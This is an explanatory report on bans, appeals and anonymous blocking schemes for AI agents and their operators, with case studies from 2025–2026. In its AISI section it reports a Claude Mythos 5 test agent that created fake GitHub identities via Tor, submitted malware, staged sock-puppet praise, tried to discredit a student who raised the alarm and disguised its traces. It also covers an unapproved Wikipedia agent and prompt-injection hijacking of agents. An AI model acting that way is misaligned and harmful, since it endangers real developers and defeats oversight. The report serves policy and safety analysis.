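In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and websites banned several AI agents, some companies that make agents, and some people who use AI tools. This section covers a selection of cases, and most of the evidence comes from the organisations that imposed the bans. They chose what to publish and could seldom follow an offender to another service.

### Propaganda accounts on ChatGPT

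On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* links them to covert campaigns that used fake journalists and a front organisation. OpenAI was banning people in these cases, because the operators used ChatGPT mainly as a writing assistant and did the rest themselves.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also forged leaked documents, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using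 ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those reports described the campaign and gave OpenAI much of its evidence. A filter that judged each request separately would have found little to block in them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. The ban took away a tool the operators used to polish articles and pitch them to editors, but it could not remove articles already published. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but it shared information about both campaigns with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

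Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators had already got past one exclusion. In August, OpenAI had also banned another Russian group, which was promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

The people behind a campaign can return after such a ban, as happened with an earlier one. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted Stop News, a Russian operation that ran fake news sites aimed at Africa and the UK. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described a second round of bans. The operators had returned to ChatGPT and were writing for the same supposed news outlets, which helped OpenAI identify them.

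They had changed their methods, though, generating far fewer images and more text, including scripts for short videos. They also asked ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators, which a ban by OpenAI could not stop them from using. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding offenders who seemed to use several AI models.

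Stop News reached few people after its return. Its main account on X had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. One YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos. The bans may not be the reason for this limited reach. OpenAI had originally rated the operation as more successful partly because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites, but later research found that those partnerships were probably fictional.

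### Accounts used to copy Claude

Commercial offenders have more to gain from returning after a ban. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Many companies distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

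| Company | Exchanges | Evidence cited by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

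None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic has not released the data behind its accusation, and it competes with all three.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic writes. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, which made it harder to spot.

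Banning single accounts probably did so little because each account handled many exchanges. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. If a replacement account cost $1, one ban every 670 exchanges would add about 0.15 cents to the price of each exchange. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. Its accounts were of several types, which made it harder to tell that they were connected.

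Filtering individual requests would not have worked well either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore had to recognise the campaign as a whole by linking accounts that their owners had tried to keep separate.

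Anthropic's countermeasures affect all three terms of the condition for deterrence, v × N < C. Better detection of coordinated accounts reduces N, the number of offences per identity. Stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most, raise C, the cost of returning. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival, which would reduce v, the profit on each exchange. It has shared technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers so that a network banned by one can't easily move to another. Anthropic did not report how well any of these measures worked. The offenders could adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

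### Perplexity and the websites

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, keeps a list of verified bots that follow its rules. One of the rules, as Search Engine Journal explains, is to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may fetch. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from the list.

Cloudflare investigated Perplexity after customers complained, according to CyberScoop. It set up test websites that prohibited all automated access and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, the programs that fetch pages under the company's own name. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth undeclared crawlers to evade website no crawl directives* reports that a second crawler then visited, posing as a Chrome browser on a Mac and switching between internet addresses. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests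 a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one, which means between a tenth and a quarter of the traffic was disguised.

Perplexity accused Cloudflare of incompetence and publicity-seeking (Daring Fireball, 2025). According to The Verge Today, Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents and that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that its agents are more like a person's browser than a crawler, because they fetch a page only when a user asks for something that needs it.

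If the second argument is right, much of the disguised traffic might be acceptable no matter who sent it, but that doesn't explain why an agent entitled to visit would need to pose as Chrome. The first argument could be right about the total, since Cloudflare might well have mistaken other companies' agents for Perplexity's. But Perplexity sometimes used BrowserBase, so some of the requests may still have been its own.

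Removing Perplexity from the list affected only its declared crawler. The disguised one had no verified status to lose, so Cloudflare also added rules that block it by its behaviour. Signed web requests would make it easier to confirm which traffic Perplexity acknowledges as its own, but an operator can leave a request unsigned. A sanction that affects only declared agents also gives operators a reason not to declare theirs, unless the behavioural rules catch most of the undeclared ones.

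In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI agent can shop on Amazon while signed in as the customer. Suspending the account would punish a customer Amazon wants to keep. A lawsuit targets the company that makes the agent, which can't escape a court order by changing the name its software uses.

### An unapproved bot on Wikipedia

In March 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia blocked an AI agent that used the account name TomWikiAssist. Its operator was the chief technology officer of Covexent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The agent said that the operator had told it to contribute to Wikipedia, but that it chose the subjects and published without human approval. Its articles covered topics such as Constitutional AI, a method of training AI models.

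A volunteer became suspicious after several articles and asked the agent whether it was an AI, which it immediately admitted, ForkLog reports. Another editor then blocked the agent, which had been editing for weeks, under the rule that bots need approval in advance. Because the block didn't depend on the quality of the articles, the editors avoided a long argument about each one.

Blocking the account did not stop the agent. It published blog posts about its treatment, and in one, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it complained that it could no longer reply on its discussion page. It also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. In another post, it conceded that the block itself was fair. None of these sources mentions a return to Wikipedia under another name.

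Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* describes an editor who tried a broader measure, a "killswitch" meant to stop any agent that runs on Claude, which amounts to a sanction on a whole model.

TomWikiAssist was an easy case because the agent answered honestly, its operator wasn't hiding, and the account name hinted that it was an AI agent. An agent that denied being an AI might have kept editing for much longer.

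### An agent that made its own accounts

In the other cases, people or companies obtained the accounts. In July 2026, an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created false identities without anyone telling it to.

AISI tested how well AI models could break into computer networks by asking agents to retrieve data hidden in small practice networks it had built. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous computer-security work. In ten runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

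In the worst run, the instructions to Mythos 5 mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. The agent noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code. It found a project there that it thought the machine downloaded software from, although the project's developers had nothing to do with the test. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks and opened an account by using a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

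The agent then hid malware in a change it submitted to the project's code. It opened several more accounts and used them to praise the change, timing the comments to look like independent opinions, as The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes. This was a small Sybil attack on the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

The attack failed because a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the malware and the maintainer refused the change, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent tried to discredit the student from another account, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left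 behind.

Some of the accounts outlasted the run that created them. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining to other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had not connected these separate runs to one another. A ban on one of those accounts could therefore have affected several instances, but each instance could have switched to another account.

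#### What follows for sanctions

Most arguments about whitewashing assume that the principal wants to return and compares the profit with the cost. AISI did not want to be on GitHub under false names and would have gained nothing from the attack. The agent created the identities because they seemed useful for its task. Raising the price of an account or threatening to sue the principal would affect such an agent only if someone had limited what it could spend or do.

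A principal can set those limits. AISI has since begun to build tighter controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test. The wholesale company could likewise prevent its purchasing agents from opening accounts, which they don't need to do to buy paper. But a website that bans an invented account may have no way to tell the principal that its agent is misbehaving. AISI found the problem itself and notified GitHub.

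Telling an agent about the harm it would do may not be enough to stop it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI without internet access. They took the agent's notes from just before it submitted the malware and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay with all 16 additions, although it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm somebody. Adding an explicit prohibition, in a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", was much more effective and stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays.

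Constantin reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in the company's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, improved partly because it recognised that it might be in a test. AISI cautions that it observed only a few events under unusual conditions, and that the models it tested were not publicly available in that form.

### How the cases compare

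| Case | What the sanction removed | How quickly it came | Evidence of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian and Iranian propaganda, 2026 | Groups of ChatGPT accounts | Iranian campaign active for up to 15 months before the announcement | None reported |
| Stop News, 2024 and 2025 | Groups of ChatGPT accounts | Second bans reported a year after the first | Clear: the operators wrote for the same fake outlets |
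| Copying of Claude, 2026 | User accounts, often run by resellers | Not reported, but MiniMax's campaign was still active when detected | Clear: new accounts replaced banned ones |
| Perplexity, 2025 | A company's verified status | Not reported | Disputed: Cloudflare says a disguised crawler took over where sites blocked the declared one |
| TomWikiAssist, 2026 | One agent's account | Within weeks | None reported |
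| Mythos 5, 2026 | Every running copy in the test | Three days after the first known action, and an hour after the alert | The agent opened extra accounts before AISI stopped it, and later runs reused some |

AISI acted fastest because it owned the computers and could stop the programs without first identifying the fake accounts. A website cannot stop a stranger's agent this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together before they could act against a whole campaign.

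The clearest evidence that banned users returned comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep detailed records of how each account uses their models. "None reported" in the other rows is much weaker evidence that a ban worked. For example, the operators of the Russian research centre could have switched to another company's chatbot the next day, and OpenAI would probably not have known.

Most of these sanctions removed something the offender could replace. Anthropic and Cloudflare also named the companies they blamed, and a company can't change its name as easily as it can replace an account. Naming a company publicly warns everyone at once, including services that share no technical system with the accuser. It also requires more confidence in the attribution than blocking an account does, and the company may readily contest it, as Perplexity did.

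## Mistaken bans, appeals and privacy

A mistaken block stops one of the wholesale company's orders, while a mistaken revocation stops all of an agent's orders until somebody reverses it. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews decisions by social networks, took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). If an appeal against a revocation took as long, an agent that places 50 orders a day would lose 3,250 orders. If the issuer had revoked the whole company's identity, its 200 agents would lose 650,000. Blocking the provider that hosts them would also affect the provider's other customers.

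Revocation can also interrupt a task halfway. The agent may have paid for furniture without arranging delivery.

Mistaken bans tend to hurt honest principals more than dishonest ones. Spammers on Twitter kept spare accounts and switched to them after a ban. The wholesale company has one name, which its suppliers know, and it can't honestly return under another. Measures that stop offenders from returning also make a wrongful ban harder to escape.

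### Malicious, faulty, hijacked and framed agents

Suppose a supplier complains that one of the company's agents ordered twelve laptops and never paid. The company may have planned the fraud, or the agent may have misread a request for two laptops. A web page may have hijacked the agent, or somebody may have framed it by using a stolen credential or inventing the complaint.

| Type of agent | First response | Lasting remedy |
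|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Suspend it and look for the principal's other agents | Exclude the principal permanently |
| Faulty | Suspend it, or remove the permission it misused | Repair and test it, then restore its permissions |
| Hijacked | Suspend that instance at once | Start a clean copy and block the source of the planted instructions |
| Framed | Limit its orders while checking the evidence | Clear its record, replace any stolen credential and sanction the accuser |

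The first response should be easy to reverse, because the cause is seldom clear at the start. The issuer can make a permanent decision after examining the agent's records.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could certify that planted instructions had hijacked an agent, which might help its principal get the order reversed. But the auditor would probably need the agent's logs, which may contain confidential business information. A dishonest principal could also claim that every fraud was a hijacking. An issuer could accept that explanation once, then require better safeguards before reinstating the agent again.

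The auditor has to be reliable too. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Signed orders protect an agent against invented complaints, because the accuser has to produce the agent's signature, but they don't help if someone hijacks the agent first. A competitor could plant instructions on a page that the company's agents read, wait for them to place bad orders, and then encourage suppliers to complain. An issuer that automatically revoked any agent after a set number of complaints would make this attack easy.

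### How often appeals succeed

Online platforms report how often people successfully challenge decisions about their accounts, but nobody publishes comparable figures for AI agents. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal to the platform and then to an independent body. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed directly to them, or nearly 50 million in two years (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). This total and the figures Automattic publishes for its social network Tumblr both include decisions about single posts as well as accounts.

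Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers only account bans. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months.

| Appeals | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| EU platforms, posts and accounts | 165 million | 30% |
| Tumblr, posts and accounts, July–December 2025 | 8,288 | 42% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions it could review, to March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
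| Anthropic, account bans, July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 3% |
| Anthropic, account bans, January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 11% |

These percentages don't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because people who think they are innocent are more likely to appeal. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the number it imposed. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that people did appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true figure is probably much lower, since many of the accounts belonged to people who could easily replace them. Anthropic may also have granted some appeals to give users a second chance, rather than because the ban was a mistake.

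Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold between the two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

#### Appeals without evidence

A right to appeal does little good if nobody can examine the reason for the ban. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions. More than 5,000 were within its remit, and it reviewed the evidence in fewer than 150 of those. In most of the others, the platform didn't supply the post that led to the suspension. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent only the user's profile description.

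If a platform doesn't supply the evidence within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Platforms don't have to follow its decisions, though, so a user can win the appeal and remain banned. The process can work when a platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech, and TikTok supplied the post in May. The centre found that the post broke no rule, and TikTok accepted its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the user's record.

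An issuer of agent credentials should therefore keep the order, the agent's signature and the reason for its decision for as long as the principal can appeal. It also needs to let the banned party prove who it is. Anthropic lets banned users log in to file an appeal, and many can also export their data. A revoked purchasing agent could likewise keep the right to appeal, cancel orders and settle bills, but not to buy anything.

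The result of a successful appeal also has to reach every service that received the revocation. Otherwise, some could keep refusing an agent that the issuer had cleared.

### Sanctions in steps

An issuer can impose sanctions milder than a permanent ban. Anthropic's sanctions, for example, include warnings, suspensions and terminations. The table shows how a longer series of steps might apply to a purchasing agent.

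| Step | Effect on the agent | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent continues, and its principal has to explain what happened | A first, minor offence |
| Rate limit | It can place five orders a day instead of 50 | Weak evidence and small possible losses |
| Narrower permissions | It can buy only paper, up to $500 | A fault that affects one kind of task |
| Suspension | It can't buy anything during the investigation | Signs of hijacking, or large possible losses |
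| Permanent revocation | It can never use that identity again | Proven fraud by the principal |
| Reinstatement | It returns, perhaps with low limits at first | A completed repair or a successful appeal |

A rate limit reduces the harm from a mistake in either direction. If every order is fraudulent and the investigation takes two days, a limit of five a day lets through 10 of them instead of 100. If the agent is innocent, the company loses 90 orders over those two days but can still place its 10 most urgent ones.

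Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which would allow another intermediate step. A supplier could close its channel for the company's agents and let the company's employees keep ordering by hand.

Leniency weakens deterrence, because an offender who gets three strikes can commit at least three offences under each identity and so profit more from it. Three strikes might be reasonable for late payments but not for stolen laptops. A principal could also spread its offences over many agents so that none received a second strike, unless the issuer counted strikes across all of the principal's agents.

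### Privacy and the power of issuers

An issuer can add up a principal's offences only if it knows which agents belong to that principal. The most direct method is to bind every agent to a legal person, but this creates a record of what people ask their agents to do.

Such a record can reveal much more than a browsing history. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search, while visits to airline websites would reveal only an interest in flying.

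Even if the public can't see the names, somebody has to collect and store them. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. A leak could also help attackers hijack agents. If they learned which websites a rich company's agent used, they would know where to plant instructions.

Services can reduce these risks by reserving identity checks for agents that spend money or could do serious harm, since an agent that only reads public pages rarely needs a named owner. Having a trusted intermediary hold the owner's name also limits who learns it, but the intermediary can still leak or misuse it.

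#### Who decides which people may use the web

If most websites required a credential, the issuers could exclude people from much of the web. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Issuers could choose which services to support, and large services could choose which issuers to accept, perhaps for commercial reasons. People might also distrust anything posted by someone without a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system that required one would exclude many people who had done nothing wrong.

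Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that a person refused by one can apply to another. They also call for outside audits, public oversight and a way for everyone to access vital services. But more issuers weaken bans. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers and each issuer gives a person one credential, a banned person can return four times. Having five issuers also doesn't help a person refused by one of them if most websites accept only that one.

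### Blocking a user without learning who it is

A website can also block someone without knowing their name. Cryptographers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for people who edit or post anonymously.

#### Nymble

Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, wanted to help websites deal with abuse from the anonymity network Tor. Wikipedia couldn't block one vandal on Tor by internet address, so it blocked Tor's known exit points and shut out honest users too. Nymble divides the necessary information between two organisations:

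1. The user connects directly to a pseudonym manager, which records their internet address and gives them a pseudonym for the day. It doesn't learn which website they want to visit.
2. The user takes the pseudonym through Tor to a nymble manager and names the website. This manager doesn't learn the user's address. It issues a ticket for each five-minute period of the day, 288 in all.
3. The user downloads the website's blocklist and checks that they are not on it. They then present the ticket for the current period. The website can't tell whether tickets from different periods belong to the same person.
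4. If the user vandalises a page, the website sends that ticket to the nymble manager, which returns a secret number called a seed. The website uses the seed to recognise and refuse the user's remaining tickets that day.

The seed does not reveal the user's earlier visits because of how the system calculates tickets:

next seed = f(current seed)

ticket = g(current seed)

The functions f and g are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, so a website with the seed for three o'clock can calculate the tickets for the rest of the day but not those from the morning.

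A Nymble block ends with the day, partly because somebody else may receive the same internet address the next day. One day is too short a block for a fraudster, and an agent in a data centre may get a new address within minutes. The Nymble paper suggests that the system could use something harder to replace than an address, such as trusted hardware.

#### BLAC

In Nymble, the two managers could identify a user by combining their records. Tsang, Au and colleagues (2010), in *BLAC*, removed that risk. A group manager gives each user one credential, which contains a secret number x that the manager never learns. At each login, the user's software chooses a random value s and calculates:

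t = H(s, website)^x

H is a hash function, and the calculation uses a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out x from t. The website keeps s and t as a ticket. Since s is different each time, the website can't tell whether two tickets came from the same user.

If the website later decides that the user misbehaved, it adds the ticket to its blocklist. At the next login, the user has to give a zero-knowledge proof that their x did not produce any ticket on the list. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A banned user can't produce the proof, and the website learns only that some banned user tried to log in.

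BLAC can also support graduated sanctions. A website can ban a user only after a set number of strikes, or take a ticket off its blacklist after a week for bad language and after a month for a copyright violation. Users can prove that a particular ticket is theirs, so a website could hear an appeal without learning the user's name.

Websites can share blocklists if the formula leaves out the website's name. A website that borrowed another's list could then infer that a user it refused had visited the other site. A banned user could also claim to have lost a credential and ask for another. Tsang, Au and colleagues suggest giving users who report a loss a credential whose uses can be linked for a while, then restoring full anonymity.

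#### Rate limits and accounts on the user's device

A website can limit anonymous users before they do anything wrong. Suppose it allows ten requests a day. For each request, the user's software combines a secret, the date and a number from 1 to 10 to produce a one-time code, and proves that it followed this rule. An eleventh request would have to repeat a code the website had already received. The website can't link the ten codes to one another. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (2021) compares running anonymous rate limits through one central operator, a group of operators or a blockchain. It favours a blockchain, but says the private transactions this approach needed were not yet available.

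BLAC slows down as its blocklist grows, because each proof covers the whole list. A later scheme, PEREA, checks only a user's most recent tickets, but an offender can escape if moderators take too long to judge the offence. Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021) set out in *SNARKBlock* to reduce the work for servers while letting several platforms block the same user.

In *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the user's device keeps the account record, including its reputation score and any ban, and the server stores only an encrypted commitment that prevents the user from secretly changing it. Before editing a Wikipedia page, for example, the user proves that the record permits the edit and gives Wikipedia a single-use "callback", which moderators can use later to change the record without knowing whose it is.

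If the moderators object to the edit, they post the callback on a public bulletin board with an instruction such as "ban" or "lower the score". The user's device has to check the board regularly and apply any instructions. If a user avoids checking, they soon can't prove that their record is up to date, and they lose access. The system also prevents them from going back to an older copy of the record.

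Penalties can vary with a user's record. In one example, users with good reputations are allowed ten edits a day and others only one. If the device only has to check the board every 24 hours, a banned user may be able to continue for up to a day, so a fast agent would also need a rate limit.

#### Personhood credentials

Anonymous blocks work only if a banned user can't easily obtain another credential. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which let people prove anonymously that they are human, and each issuer gives a person at most one. The issuer might check a tax number or a passport, which requires some contact with the offline world that an AI system can't fake.

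When the person joins a website, their device proves that it holds a valid credential and creates a pseudonym for that site. The credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site but a different one on every other site. The website can therefore ban the pseudonym and refuse the person if they try to rejoin. Even if the websites and the issuer combined their records, they couldn't use the credential to link the person's accounts on different sites.

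A person could also use the credential to vouch for their AI agents. The website would know that several agents belonged to the same person, but not who that person was. If the person ignored complaints, the website could suspend their right to vouch for agents. Someone whose agent had been hijacked would get a chance to repair it before being suspended.

A mistaken ban would be especially serious because the person couldn't start again with another credential from the same issuer. If the issuer easily replaces credentials reported lost or stolen, banned users can get new ones, but strict replacement rules may lock out someone who has merely lost a phone.

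Anonymity also makes it harder to recover losses. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a victim can't sue a principal nobody can identify, and a personhood credential alone doesn't provide a name. A supplier could refuse further orders from the person behind the twelve laptops but couldn't send them a bill, so it might accept anonymous agents only if they paid in advance.

#### What these schemes cost and whom users must trust

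| Scheme | What others must be trusted to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nymble | The two managers must not combine their records, and neither may frame users or help them escape blocks | Under 1 millisecond for a website to check a ticket against 500 blocks, and about 2 seconds for a complete remote login |
| BLAC | The group manager must enrol only legitimate users, once each | About 1.2 seconds per login with 400 blocks, rising with the length of the list |
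| zk-promises | Whoever opens accounts must stop banned users from opening more, and the server must check proofs correctly | Under 4 milliseconds for the server and under a second for the user |
| Personhood credentials | The issuer must give each person only one, create no fake ones and protect its enrolment records | Enrolment and periodic renewal for each person |

BLAC would be impractical for a very large service. If its list were as long as Anthropic's list of bans from the first half of 2026, each login would take nearly nine hours at the measured speed and transfer about 3 gigabytes. That speed was measured on an old desktop computer, but a computer a hundred times faster would still need about five minutes. The newer zk-promises is much faster, but *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) warns that the software is for performance tests only and is "full of security vulnerabilities".

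None of these schemes appears to be in use for AI agents. Nymble, BLAC and zk-promises are research prototypes designed for human users. Personhood credentials are closer to everyday use. British Columbia issues a similar credential, and Worldcoin, a private proof-of-personhood system, reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Both identify people, so a service would still need a way to verify that a person had authorised a particular agent. Anonymous Bot Authentication, the proposal to limit automated traffic without linking requests to a sender, targets agents more directly, but it is not yet a standard.

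## Which approach holds up as agents multiply

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management system, since May 2026. Many of these may do little or nothing, like the placeholders on the ERC-8004 registry, so traffic is a better guide to growth. However, no company can observe the whole web, and each counts traffic differently. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of web page requests in June to bots, while the technology company Thales attributed 53% of traffic to them. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

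Most AI traffic still comes from crawlers that only read pages. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from DataDome, a security company that counts crawlers as agents. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the second, and two Meta crawlers made half of them. Browsers run by AI agents, which can fill in forms and place orders, made 58.2 million requests in September. That was less than 1% of the average monthly total, but nearly five times August's number. Osmonbekov also cites the security company HUMAN, which found that traffic from agents that act on web pages had grown about 80-fold in a year.

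If DataDome's total kept growing at the same rate, it would quadruple in a year. A filter with the same error rate would then check four times as many actions and wrongly block four times as many legitimate ones. Revoking an agent's identity once can stop it however many requests it makes, but only if its owner can't easily replace the agent.

### What each approach costs an offender

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how the price of an identity changes the result. Suppose each successful harmful act earns the offender $10.

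If a filter blocks 90% of harmful acts, an offender who makes a million attempts still succeeds 100,000 times. At $10 per success, the offender earns $1 million. A blocked attempt carries no penalty, so the attack is profitable if each attempt costs less than $1.

Suppose a service has no filter but revokes identities. It detects 10% of harmful acts after they happen, so an offender commits ten on average by the first detection. Another 50 follow before the revocation takes effect, making 60 acts per identity. Detecting every act immediately would reduce the total only to 51, while cutting the delay from 50 acts to 5 would reduce it to 15.

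A service can also use both, counting each blocked attempt against the identity that made it and revoking the identity at the fifth catch. The general formula is:

successes per identity = (1 − r) × (k ÷ r + d)

Here r is the filter's recall, k is the number of catches that triggers revocation, and d is the number of further attempts before the revocation takes effect. If the service revokes the identity at once, d is zero, and the offender gets 5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56 successes per identity.

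| Approach | Harmful successes | Offender's earnings | The attack stops paying when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100,000 per million attempts | $1 million | Each attempt costs more than $1 |
| Revocation alone | 60 per identity | $600 per identity | A new identity costs more than $600 |
| Both | 0.56 per identity | $5.56 per identity | A new identity costs more than $5.56 |

Combining revocation with the filter lowers the identity price needed for deterrence about a hundredfold, but ten cents is still far too low. An offender could buy about 180,000 identities for $18,000 and use them to make a million attempts. The filter would let through 100,000 acts worth $1 million, the same number as without revocation, so revocation would add almost nothing.

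### What false alarms cost honest agents

Suppose a million honest agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of those actions. That comes to a million wrong blocks a day, or one per agent on average. Most agents could retry or take another route. If the service also revokes identities, how many alarms it allows before revoking one matters a great deal.

The table assumes that the count resets each day and that nobody reinstates a revoked agent. The last column is for an agent that only commits fraud and stops each day when one more catch would reach the limit.

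| Alarms that trigger revocation | Honest agents removed each day | Honest agents removed in a year | Fraud per identity before revocation | Daily fraud just below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632,000 (63%) | Nearly all | $1.11 | None |
| 5 | About 3,600 (0.4%) | About 74% | $5.56 | $4.44 |
| 10 | About one every nine days | About 40 agents | $11.11 | $10.00 |

Even at 0.4% of agents, removals build up over a year. Reviewing 3,600 appeals a day, at an hour each, would take 450 people working full time. Raising the limit from five alarms to ten almost eliminates wrongful revocations and only doubles the identity price needed to deter fraud. If a service never reset the count, a limit of five would remove more than half of the honest agents within five days.

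These results depend on a very low false-alarm rate. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems mistakenly placed "soft blocks" on 7% to 15% of real traffic. At 7%, an honest agent would reach its fifth alarm after about 71 actions.

#### Staying under the limit

If the service revoked an agent at its fifth alarm in a day, a principal whose 200 agents each stopped after being caught four times would earn about $889 a day from fraud, or $324,000 a year, and never have an agent revoked. If the agents also did honest work, that work would trigger about one false alarm per agent each day. Each agent would then have to stop after being caught three times, which would reduce the fraud to about $667 a day.

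Counting alarms across all of a principal's agents closes most of this gap, but the limit has to rise with the number of agents. An honest company with 200 such agents would get about 200 false alarms a day, so a company-wide limit of five would ban it almost at once. A limit of 250 would wrongly catch an honest company less than once in five years, because random variation is smaller relative to a large total. A dishonest company doing the same honest work could also be caught cheating about 50 times a day before reaching that limit, and cheating that much would earn it about $56 a day.

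### When many agents fail together

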